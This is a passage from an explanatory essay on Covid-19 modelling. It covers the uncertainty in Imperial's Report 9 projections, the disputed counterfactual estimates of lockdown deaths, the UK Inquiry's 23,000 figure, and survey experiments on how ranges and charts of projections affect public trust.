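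The outcome depends so much on timing because the risk of death rises steeply with age. With Report 9's fatality ratios of 9.3% for people over 80 and 0.15% for people in their forties, one infection in the older group leads to as many deaths as 62 in the younger. A package of interventions can therefore reduce infections and still increase deaths. Some critics instead attributed the increase to children kept at home infecting their older relatives, but when Rice and colleagues raised the infection rate at home to an extremely high level, the result hardly changed.

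The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, gave the result in its headline without the conditions. The scenarios assumed that the government would lift all measures after three or four months and never reimpose them, and that no vaccine would arrive. By October, when the paper came out, the government was already reimposing restrictions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Mark Woolhouse said the result belonged to a "specific, and probably unrealistic, scenario" and was not a prediction. Matt Keeling said the paper made the three-month limit clear but the press release did not. The projection reached newspapers without its conditions, as one from the same model had seven months earlier, in Report 9.

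Graeme Ackland, who led the Edinburgh study, asked in an accompanying article why the government had ignored this advice. Roland Salmon replied in a letter about *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that Report 9 had recommended suppression, including school closures. Both men read the paper correctly, since closing schools adds deaths in its three-month mitigation scenarios but prevents a great many in its suppression scenarios.

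*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later modelling study, used actual school closure dates and data from 2020 to 2022. Its median estimate was that closures increased British Covid-19 deaths by 7%, the largest increase among 74 countries. In Thailand, closures reduced deaths by an estimated 73%. The effect the Edinburgh team described may therefore have been real in Britain, though 7% is small and comes from another simulation.

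### Which inputs drove the death totals

The scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań also measured how uncertain the projected death totals were. They counted 940 inputs in CovidSim, many of which the Covid-19 runs did not use. With advice from the Imperial team, they tested 60, and for their main analysis they kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, both with all four measures in force.

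To compare the uncertainty going in with the uncertainty coming out, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

amplification = CV(projected deaths) / CV(inputs)

| | R0 of 2.4, earliest trigger | R0 of 2.6, latest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average variation of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation of projected deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
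| Share of the spread due to three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |

In the first scenario, a 10% uncertainty in the inputs leads to an uncertainty of about 31% in the projected deaths. The three inputs in the last row are how far distancing reduces contacts, how soon people with symptoms isolate, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious. The first two describe how people behave under the policy, and the third matters mainly at the start of the epidemic.

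Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs reached five or six times as many. The 8,700 was at the lower edge of the 68% interval, so about five runs in six gave a higher total. Report 9's figure for the second scenario was also near the lower edge, so its single numbers were low as well as uncertain. The spread is lopsided because deaths can't fall below zero, while an uncontrolled epidemic can grow very large.

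These intervals also exclude uncertainty in R0 and the trigger, which the analysis fixed within each scenario. Recorded deaths still rose earlier and faster than simulated deaths in both cases, which fits the Edinburgh finding that the epidemic had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed.

A table without intervals does not show which of its figures are much less certain than others. The figure of 510,000 deaths was for an epidemic without controls, so it did not depend on the two behavioural inputs, compliance with distancing and isolation. It was therefore one of the safer numbers in Report 9, although it still depended on the fatality ratio. The low totals under suppression were less certain, and Ferguson had drawn on these when he told MPs that deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000. Even with action at the earliest trigger, the average was not far below 20,000 and the distribution had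 a long upper tail, so there was a considerable chance of exceeding that number.

The uncertainty has less effect on the ranking of policies. If people comply with distancing less than the team assumed, deaths rise in every scenario that includes distancing, but acting early still leads to fewer deaths than acting late.

Ferguson accepted part of this criticism. He said the program was too slow for much sensitivity analysis in the time available, and that with more time his team would have tried a wider range of effects for distancing and household quarantine. In his second statement, he described the assumed reductions in contacts as "illustrative" because the policies were untried and there were no data on them. That was a reasonable way to start, but it meant that a round number chosen for illustration was one of the inputs that most influenced the low totals.

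### Recorded deaths beside the table's rows

Report 9's suppression totals cover two years, to about March 2022. The UK's recorded toll had already reached almost 138,000 in 2021. Ferguson said that Bulgaria's excess deaths over two months amounted to 0.25% of its population, a larger share than the UK lost in the first two years of the pandemic. For a population of 67 million, that puts UK excess deaths over those two years below about 168,000. The two UK figures use different definitions and include Northern Ireland, but they are close enough to show where the outcome falls among Report 9's totals.

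| Scenario in Report 9 | Projected deaths | 138,000 as a multiple | 168,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action, R0 of 2.4 | 510,000 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Best mitigation package, R0 of 2.4 | 258,000 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Suppression with schools open, R0 of 2.6, latest trigger | 120,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All four measures, R0 of 2.6, latest trigger | 48,000 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| All four measures, R0 of 2.4, earliest trigger | 8,700 | 16 | 19 |

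Britain followed none of these policies, so its recorded death total is not a sound basis for calling the model alarmist (by comparison with the first row) or complacent (by comparison with the last). After the first lockdown, restrictions came and went for another year with no fixed trigger. More transmissible variants increased deaths, while vaccines, which Report 9 did not include in its scenarios, reduced them from the winter of 2020–21. Even if the recorded total had matched a row exactly, the match could have come from errors that cancelled out.

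The suppression table's underestimate of first-wave deaths is a firmer criticism, because vaccines and later variants had nothing to do with it.

Ferguson told the Inquiry that the two-year scenarios were not meant as precise forecasts. He compared them with climate projections, which are useful even though nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. The comparison fairly describes the purpose of such work, but climate modellers can check their models against many decades of records, while his team in March 2020 had a few weeks of data on a new disease.

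He also noted that Report 12's projection of 20 million deaths worldwide under mitigation compares well with later estimates of 15 to 20 million excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. The close match may be luck, because many countries suppressed the virus instead of mitigating it, and the projection left out vaccines and deadlier variants. The same objection applies to judging Report 9 by the British total.

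Thomas House of the University of Manchester, a member of the government's own modelling group, told the Inquiry of "multiple serious errors in models and estimates presented to the Government" in March 2020. Ferguson says House did not specify them. He assumed House meant the speed of the epidemic, and replied that cases in mid-March had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days, "within the range explored by Report 9". The shortest doubling time in that range was 3.8 days, so his reply is only just correct, and in June 2020 he had told MPs that the epidemic at its fastest had doubled every 3.3 days. He has consistently stood by the report's "fundamental conclusions" and its results, given the data available at the time.

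Bulgaria comes closer to Report 9's unmitigated scenario than Britain does. According to Ferguson, it locked down early in spring 2020 and saw few deaths, then lifted most restrictions by the autumn. In November and December, 0.25% of its population died, and a wave of the Alpha variant killed another 0.2% between March and May 2021. The two waves together killed 0.45% of the population, compared with the 0.78% that Report 9 projected would die in Britain if nobody acted. The comparison is rough because Bulgaria's health service and population differ from Britain's, and Alpha spread faster than the original virus. But it suggests that several hundred thousand deaths were plausible in a country of Britain's size that let the epidemic spread.

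## Estimates of deaths under policies that were not followed

Critics who call the projection of 510,000 deaths alarmist and defenders who say the lockdown prevented those deaths are both making claims about an epidemic that Britain never had. Bulgaria is only a rough guide to how that epidemic would have gone. Researchers have also fitted models to recorded deaths, studied countries with milder policies, and tried to estimate when infections began to fall. Their results differ widely, partly because "without a lockdown" can mean either that nobody takes precautions or that people keep taking the precautions they already were.

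### Eleven European countries

In June 2020 an Imperial team reported in *Nature* that control measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May in 11 European countries, including the UK, Italy, Spain, Germany and Sweden. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra et al., 2020), published that April, is a technical description of the team's model.

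The team worked backwards from deaths, because too many infections go unreported for case counts to be a good guide, according to Wighton, in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, an article for Imperial's website. It then had to decide what had made transmission fall. It considered five measures: self-isolation, social distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdown. In the model, each measure multiplies the reproduction number by a fixed factor from the day a government introduces it:

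R(t) = R0 × (the factors of all measures in force on day t, multiplied together)

A factor of 0.5 means that a measure halves transmission. The team looked for the factors that best reproduced the recorded deaths. It assumed that each measure worked equally well in every country, although it let the effect of lockdown vary more.

On average, R fell by 82%, to below one. *The coronavirus response*, an article about the Imperial models, quotes the team's estimate that lockdown alone cut transmission by 81%, with an interval of 75% to 87%. Governments had introduced the other measures so close together that the team couldn't identify their separate effects.

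The team estimated that 3.1 million deaths were averted (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million) by subtracting recorded deaths from the number the model gave with no measures at all. It also estimated that 12 to 15 million people had caught the virus, or 3.2% to 4% of the population, which implies about 375 million inhabitants. The averted deaths are therefore about 0.83% of the population, close to Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths, which is 0.78% of the population of Great Britain. The two percentages are probably similar because both describe an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour, so the 3.1 million is not independent evidence for the 510,000.

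The main objection is that the team attributed voluntary changes in behaviour to policy. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, presented to the Royal Statistical Society, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that R in this model can change only on days when a government acts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each case at first infects four others, that frightened people reduce this to 1.6 in the fortnight before lockdown, and that lockdown then reduces it to 0.8. Lockdown has halved transmission, but a model that can't represent the earlier, gradual decline may attribute the whole 80% fall, from 4 to 0.8, to lockdown.

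Sweden should have been a check on this, since it had no lockdown. But the team treated the last measure Sweden introduced as a lockdown, so the fall in Swedish transmission could not count as evidence that a country might reduce transmission without one. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper in which Chin, Ioannidis, Tanner and Cripps called effect estimates of this sort "non-robust and highly model-dependent".

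If only about 4% of people had caught the virus, immunity can't have stopped the epidemic, so people must have stopped it by keeping apart, whether or not anyone had ordered them to. The 3.1 million is still a fair estimate of the deaths that all this behaviour prevented, provided the fatality ratio is right, but it is a poor estimate of the deaths that the orders prevented. Seth Flaxman nevertheless told Imperial's website it was "clear to us" that interventions had saved about 3.1 million lives, and the Belgian state cited the study in court to show that its policy had saved 120,000.

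Nobody has measured precisely how much of the fall in transmission was due to voluntary action. Nicholas Irons, an Oxford statistician who contributed to the published discussion of Wood and colleagues' paper, cites a finding that government policy explained only 60% of the fall in American employment in spring 2020. The finding concerns employment rather than transmission, but it suggests that people did a good deal voluntarily.

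Comparing more countries is of limited help. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, note that governments acted at such similar times in the first wave that robust effects are difficult to identify. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) examined 130 countries in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*. They regard the general effect of the measures on transmission as proven, but not the relative effects of different measures on deaths.

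### Sweden and the Omicron winter

Sweden restricted gatherings and gave advice in spring 2020 but never ordered people to stay at home. Fewer than 6,000 people died there in the first wave. Ferguson had told the House of Lords that the very high Uppsala projections for Sweden came from a separate model, but his own group at Imperial had also published a projection. According to Wood and colleagues, Imperial's Report 12 projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised social distancing short of a full lockdown. They consider this the scenario closest to what Sweden did.

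The projection was about six times too high. Wood and colleagues call this the only first-wave test of what the models predicted would happen without a lockdown.

Defenders of the models point out that Swedes also changed their behaviour. Swedes cut their social contacts by about 70%, if Johan Giesecke's figure is right, and this probably explains most of the error. But the scenario already assumed distancing by everyone, so the modellers must have underestimated how much distancing people would do without an order, or how well it would work. A government needs to know both when choosing between advice and orders.

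The 35,000 deaths amount to 0.34% of Sweden's population, close to the 0.40% that Report 9 projected for Britain under its best mitigation package. Sweden's experience is therefore evidence against the projection of 258,000 deaths, which was for a country that slows the epidemic without a lockdown, though the strength of that evidence is uncertain because Swedes may differ from Britons. It is little test of the projection of 510,000, which assumed no precautions. In the published discussion, Daniela De Angelis, a Cambridge statistician who worked on the models that advised the British government, asked whether such comparisons make sense at all, given differences in culture, health systems and definitions of a death.

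A second test came in December 2021, when ministers declined to lock England down against Omicron. Hospital bed occupancy was within the range of a University of Warwick scenario that assumed Omicron was 10% as severe as Delta. Wood and colleagues write that the modellers' committee had not presented that scenario as credible and had given more prominence to projections from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose ranges were narrower. They attribute the narrower ranges largely to the School's neglect of uncertainty about the vaccines. If so, the committee preferred the less informative model because it looked more precise.

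Wood and colleagues also object that the committee regularly attached probabilities to its projections while insisting that they weren't predictions. Such a probability holds only if the world is sufficiently like the model. A minister can't act on it without some idea of how likely that is, which the committee was in effect declining to give.

### Variation between people

Another criticism is that the 510,000 estimate itself may be too high. People who are more susceptible or meet far more people tend to be infected first. Those who remain are less likely to catch the virus, so the epidemic slows sooner than it would in a population of identical people. Report 9 let infectiousness vary, but that alone doesn't have this effect, because someone who would infect many others isn't necessarily quicker to catch the virus.

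Wood and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let S be the share of people still susceptible, I the share infectious, and γ the rate at which infectious people recover. If susceptibility or contact rates follow a gamma distribution, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = −R0 × γ × S^λ × I

The exponent λ is 1 when everyone is alike and rises with the variation between people. Once a fifth of the population has caught the virus, S is 0.8. Each infectious person then infects others at 80% of the original rate if λ is 1, and at 52% (0.8^2.9) if λ is 2.9.

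The share of the population that eventually catches the virus, x, satisfies

x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) × R0 × x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

As λ approaches 1, this becomes the equation for an evenly mixing population, which gives 88% for an R0 of 2.4. Solving it for other values gives the following shares.

| λ | What it represents | Share infected, R0 of 2.4 | Share infected, R0 of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No variation | 88% | 94% |
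| 1.2 | Variation by age, as in the government's models | 80% | 88% |
| 2.9 | An estimate for England and Scotland by Gabriela Gomes and others | 44% | 51% |
| 4.1 | The lower end of estimates for several American cities | 33% | 39% |

The 80% in the second row is close to Report 9's 81%. The estimate for England and Scotland lowers the share to 44%. Multiplying that by 65 million people and a fatality ratio of 0.9% gives about 257,000 deaths instead of 474,000. By this argument, Report 9's total was nearly double what it should have been, even for an unmitigated epidemic.

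The weak point is λ, which nobody can observe directly. Greater variation and stricter distancing both flatten an epidemic, so the data may fit either explanation. Gomes and two coauthors tested this for the published discussion by simulating epidemics and estimating the inputs from the results. With a single epidemic, the estimates of variation and distancing had a correlation of more than 0.8, so an error in one led to an error in the other. Fitting two epidemics with different starting levels reduced the problem considerably. They add that models without variation have similar difficulty separating R0 from the date distancing began. Their method seems sound in simulation, where both epidemics share the same inputs, but real regions may not share them.

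Bulgaria provides weak evidence that the estimate based on a λ of 2.9 is too low. Its two waves killed a slightly larger share of the population than the 0.40% that this estimate implies for a whole unmitigated epidemic in Britain, though the comparison is rough. In any case, a total of 257,000 deaths would hardly have changed the decision in March 2020. It is about the same as Report 9's figure for its best mitigation package, which the team rejected because hospitals could not have coped.

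Wood and colleagues use the half-million figure themselves to estimate what the restrictions cost per year of life saved. They subtract recorded deaths, which leaves about 300,000 lives that the restrictions might have saved, or 3 million years of life at ten years each. They put borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion, or about £333,000 per year of life. That is more than ten times the £30,000 that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence usually allows for a new drug.

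Irons objects that Wood and colleagues blame the restrictions for all the economic damage, even though people would have stayed away from shops and workplaces anyway. The Imperial team's 11-country study made the reverse mistake of crediting policy with the benefits of voluntary caution. Wood and colleagues also treat 300,000 deaths as an upper bound, although overwhelmed hospitals could have pushed the toll above 510,000.

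### When infections began to fall

If infections were already falling before 23 March, the lockdown can't have started the decline. Cases and deaths were still rising that day, but both lag behind infections. Wood and colleagues add that when deaths rise before a lockdown and fall after it, this doesn't prove that the lockdown caused the fall, no matter how many countries it happened in. They argue that governments lock down as a last resort, while deaths are rising, and that every wave eventually falls.

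To date the turn, they reconstructed infections from deaths:

expected deaths on day t = Σ (fatal infections on day t − d) × π(d)

Here π(d) is the chance that a fatal infection leads to death after d days, and Σ sums over all possible delays. In the distribution they used, half of these deaths come within about 23 days of infection. They then searched for the smooth curve of infections that best explained the deaths.

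In England, the estimated infection curve peaks before the first lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun suggests a slightly earlier peak. Across ten European countries, only the first Belgian and second Italian lockdowns coincided with the peak in infections. When Wood and colleagues refitted the 11-country model for England, letting R change smoothly instead of in steps, that model's peak also moved to before lockdown.

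Wood and colleagues had complained that rising infections up to lockdown were "built into" the Cambridge group's model. De Angelis, Paul Birrell and Joel Kandiah responded with new analyses that let transmission change earlier. In these analyses, R fell before 23 March but stayed above one in England as a whole, and infections kept rising. In London, however, R fell below one before the lockdown when they used Wood's distribution of delays.

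They also tested Wood's method on artificial data in which infections peaked on the day of lockdown and then dropped suddenly. For two English regions, the method put the peak four or five days too early, because a smooth curve can't follow a sudden drop. Wood had checked for this problem in earlier papers and found the timing robust. The test shows that the method can make this error, but not whether it did so with the real data. An error of that size would be large relative to the dispute, which is over about a week.

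The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pieter Streicher and Alex Broadbent, of the University of Johannesburg, noticed that successive Imperial papers placed more of the fall in R before the lockdown. In the 11-country study, R in Britain drops from about 4 to 0.7 on 23 March. In a paper from July 2021, it starts falling just before 16 March and has reached 0.7 in London by the 23rd.

Even if infections had already peaked, a lockdown could still have saved many lives by making infections fall faster, and Wood and colleagues accept that it probably did. De Angelis's group estimated that 178,000 more people would have died in England (interval 124,000 to 236,000) if contacts and transmission had stayed as they were just before lockdown. Only 2,700 of these additional deaths would have been in London. This scenario is more realistic than one without any precautions, but it assumes that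 people would not have become more careful as deaths mounted.

Kevin Fong, Tim Cook and Charlotte Summers, doctors who worked in the NHS response, argued that hospitals needed admissions to fall quickly because patients without Covid-19 already occupied 83% of intensive care beds in January 2020. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, supported Wood's timing and argued that immunity might explain it, since antibody tests can miss past infections. The July 2021 paper estimates that only 8% to 22% of people, depending on the region, had caught the virus by December 2020, which makes voluntary caution a likelier explanation.

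### American states

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, made a broader case against the restrictions in their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake*. They compared American states and found that those with stricter measures did not have lower Covid-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. Epidemiologists commonly object to such comparisons because places where many people are already dying tend to impose the strictest rules, which can hide a real benefit.

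Irons and Adrian Raftery tried to estimate directly how the measures affected transmission. In his comment on Wood and colleagues, Irons reports that the measures saved about 860,000 American lives in 2020 and that infections in the United States did not generally peak before restrictions began. This estimate is well below Report 9's 2.2 million, although it covers only one year. Irons and Raftery also found that closing schools was not worth its cost, which supports some of the criticism of the policies.

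### The Inquiry's 23,000

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), published on 20 November, concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier. Its executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

The estimate came from Ferguson's evidence and from a July 2021 paper by Knock, Whittles and colleagues. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* modelled England's seven NHS regions and fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys. The researchers then changed the date of the lockdown in the model to estimate how many people would have died.

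| Lockdown | First-wave deaths in England | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened (model estimate) | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first two rows differ by 23,000 deaths, close to the reduction of "at least a half" that Ferguson had given MPs in June 2020. The interval for the earlier lockdown gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, or 21% to 67%. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, but warned that it might also have led to a larger second wave. The executive summary limited the estimate to the first wave but left out the interval.

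Another study suggests that even this range is too narrow. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England* estimates that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if both voluntary distancing and lockdown had started a week earlier. An interval from one model doesn't account for the different results that another model might produce.

On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah. The Inquiry's report is outside the regulator's legal remit, so he was offering advice, and he stressed that he was not questioning the report's conclusions about the timing of lockdown. His first criticism was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how confident anyone could be in the 48% figure.

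His second point was that the number was for a different policy. The government had asked people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, and Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that these voluntary measures also began a week earlier in the modelled case.

| | Voluntary measures | Mandatory lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| The executive summary's counterfactual | No change mentioned | 16 March or immediately after |
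| The modelled counterfactual | 9 March | 16 March |

In the modelled scenario, people have already been keeping apart for a week when the lockdown begins. Some of the 23,000 is therefore due to that extra week of voluntary caution, and a lockdown on 16 March without it would presumably have saved fewer lives. The Inquiry could hardly have known this, because Knock and colleagues describe the scenario only as starting the lockdown a week earlier. The Office for Statistics Regulation acknowledged that the paper did not spell out the extra week of caution. In this case, the condition was already missing from the paper before any journalist or politician repeated the figure.

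In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and blamed the effort to condense an 800-page report. He noted that, in the main text, modellers "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by 23,000. He said that Hallett's conclusion drew on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses, and did not depend on one model. He added that the Inquiry, which had eight more reports to come, had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries and would publish his letter beside the report.

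Connah answered the second criticism by saying that the paper had not made the voluntary measures clear, that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", and that the report had already explained the uncertainty of modelling. But readers still need to know which policy the number describes, however wide the interval, and the executive summary had presented it as an estimate for the lockdown alone.

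Neither letter estimates how many of the 23,000 deaths a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented by itself. That depends on when infections began to fall, which is disputed. If Wood and colleagues are right that English infections were falling before 23 March, the voluntary measures may account for much of the reduction in deaths. If De Angelis's group is right, the lockdown accounts for more of it. Both groups find that transmission was already dropping before the lockdown, so the contribution of the voluntary measures is unlikely to be small.

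## Experiments and trials of ways to present projections

Modellers and officials have offered plenty of advice on how to stop people repeating conditional figures as predictions, as many did in 2020. Researchers can test some of this advice in survey experiments by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same text or chart and comparing their answers.

### Alarm, criticism and reversals

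In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, ran five such experiments with more than 6,000 American adults. They varied how politicians and journalists described Covid-19 models, then measured support for using the models to decide on lockdowns and reopening, and support for science in general. Their paper appeared in *Science Advances*, and Cornell summarised it in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020).

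In one experiment, some people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models. This lowered their support for using models to guide reopening by 13%, and also reduced their support for science. Criticism from Republicans had no effect, apparently because people expected it. Support for the science from Republican governors who had broken with their party also had no effect. If these results hold outside a survey, Senator Rand Paul's attack on Ferguson that May probably changed few people's views.

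Kreps and Kriner also tested alarming language, such as an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Such language raised support for using models by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. They warned that this gain may not last, because dire projections provoke a backlash if the communicator hides the uncertainty and the projection later proves wrong. Cornell's summary doesn't include the size of the backlash, so it is unclear whether it would exceed the gain. People may also react to a reversal that never happened, such as Ferguson's supposed change of estimate in March 2020.

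Kreps said that leaders and journalists can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. In PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, she advised scientists to "acknowledge that models are simplifications of reality". The article introduces this quotation by saying that scientists should "sidestep uncertainty altogether", which is nearly the opposite of her advice. Kriner added that the effects might have changed within months, as the science became more politicised.

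### Ranges and verbal warnings

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough tests of how to express uncertainty, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number. Another saw the number with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. A third saw the number with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average scores, with higher scores meaning more of what was measured.

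| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but did not significantly lower their trust in it or in the writers. The verbal warning lowered trust in both. Across all four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning reduced it by 0.55.

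Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't make people see it as less certain, so the "about" in Ferguson's "about 20,000" probably conveyed very little uncertainty to MPs. In the third experiment, a range without a central number lowered trust, while the same range beside a central number did not. This supports Nicholas Davies's statement to MPs that modellers have to anchor an estimate somewhere. In the fourth experiment, on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

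The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Printing the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the 3.9% rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably change trust in it or in the statisticians. This is good evidence that a newspaper can print a range without losing its readers' trust.

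People may react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this with Covid-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. They then showed 2,309 people in the UK either current or projected Covid-19 deaths. In both studies, giving a range had little effect on trust, but saying only that the number was uncertain could reduce trust in the number and its source.

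Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier Covid-19 study in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. This result may differ from theirs because one study asked about scientists in general and the other about the people who had produced the figure. It is therefore less certain for projected deaths than for unemployment that giving a range does not reduce trust.

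These experiments deal with uncertainty expressed as a range around one number, as in IHME's intervals. They measured trust and perceived uncertainty, but not whether readers remembered which policy a projection was based on. Someone who sees a projection of 20,000 deaths with an accurate range can still forget that it depends on a lockdown.

### Charts of Covid-19 forecasts

Published charts of projections usually showed uncertainty but rarely showed scenarios. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) counted 57 charts of forecasts and projections, of which 48 indicated uncertainty. Twenty-nine of those used a prediction interval, and only five showed several hypothetical outcomes, for instance under different control measures.

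In October 2020, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues showed each of 1,200 Californians one of 16 charts of COVID-19 deaths in their state (*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, 2022). The charts combined eight ways of drawing the forecast with either weekly or cumulative deaths. Participants answered the same 12 questions about risk, on a seven-point scale, before and after seeing their chart.

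In the first experiment, charts of cumulative deaths raised people's estimates of the risk to themselves and others, while charts of weekly deaths based on the same data hardly changed them. Weekly deaths were falling at the time, but a cumulative total can never fall. The researchers repeated the test in December, when deaths were rising in California and flatter in New York. Across both experiments, cumulative charts consistently raised the estimates and weekly charts had mixed effects.

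How the forecast was drawn mattered less. Charts that showed every available model raised people's average estimates of their risk by 0.14 points and charts with a 95% interval raised them by 0.09, while the average fell by 0.03 among people who saw a 50% interval. Padilla and colleagues emphasise that charts with six or more models raised estimates most, but a chart with no forecast raised them by 0.13, almost as much. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show which chart gave people a more accurate idea of their risk.

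The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that widens with time because the storm's path becomes less certain. Many people think the cone shows the storm growing, and Padilla and colleagues report that this mistake persists even after training, but that a map with many separate possible paths avoids it. Deborah Birx made a comparable mistake on 31 March 2020, when she described the uncertainty band around IHME's curve as room to reduce deaths.

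*Vistrust* (2023), a crowd-sourced study of Covid-19 and crop disease charts, found that complex charts can lower trust and lead people to judge more by feeling. *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 study that used Covid-19 as its example, argues that charts that explain how the data arose could help readers understand risks that build up over time.

### Climate negotiators and business students

The closest evidence on legislators comes from the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. According to *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. The researchers asked each person how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100, then showed them projections from 30 climate models and asked again.

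The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of warming above a certain level, and the models put it at 60%. If she gives the models a weight of one third, her new estimate is

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 60%) ≈ 33%

A group of European MBA students started with similar beliefs but moved them closer to the models' projections. Among the policymakers, the negotiators were the most reluctant to change their minds, according to a summary titled *Communication*.

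The researchers used three versions of the chart. One showed the middle 90% of the projections as a box, another added the projections outside that range, and the third showed all 30. The students answered much the same whichever version they saw, but the policymakers moved further towards the models when they saw the individual projections as well as the range.

A test on students alone would therefore have missed an effect that matters for policymakers, which is a good reason not to apply survey results directly to a parliament. Giving a range probably reduces trust little among officials too, since they see ranges often. Changing what they already believe may be harder. Ferguson made a similar point when he told the Lords that policymakers tended to assume reality would be milder than the reasonable worst case. But negotiators come to a conference with national positions to defend, and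 MPs facing a new disease may have held weaker beliefs.

### The Scenario Modeling Hub

In December 2020, American modellers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a companion to the Forecast Hub, which had been collecting short-term forecasts since April. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed its first 16 rounds, which ran from February 2021 to November 2022. Justin Lessler, the modeller behind the leaked projection of May 2020, was a co-author.

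In nearly every round, the organisers and public health officials chose two important unknowns and set a high and a low value for each, which gave four scenarios. In Round 6 the unknowns were how many people would be vaccinated and how easily the Delta variant spread. Comparing two scenarios that differ only in vaccination shows what a government could achieve by getting more people vaccinated. Comparing two that differ only in the variant shows how much depends on how easily it spreads, which a government cannot influence.

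Between four and nine teams then ran their own models for all four scenarios. They projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, with probabilities. To combine the results, the Hub dropped the highest and lowest probabilities and averaged the rest.

Averaging probabilities preserves the differences between models' projections. Suppose one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 500 to 600. Averaging the limits of the two ranges gives 300 to 400, which overlaps neither projection. Averaging the probabilities gives each original range half the weight, so a reader can see that the projections differ.

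The Hub's 95% intervals apply only if the scenario's assumptions match what actually happens. Howerton and colleagues calculated how often the intervals contained the recorded number for the scenarios and weeks that came closest to matching.

| Projection | Combined model | Typical single model (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 79% | 40% |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Weekly deaths | 78% | 42% |

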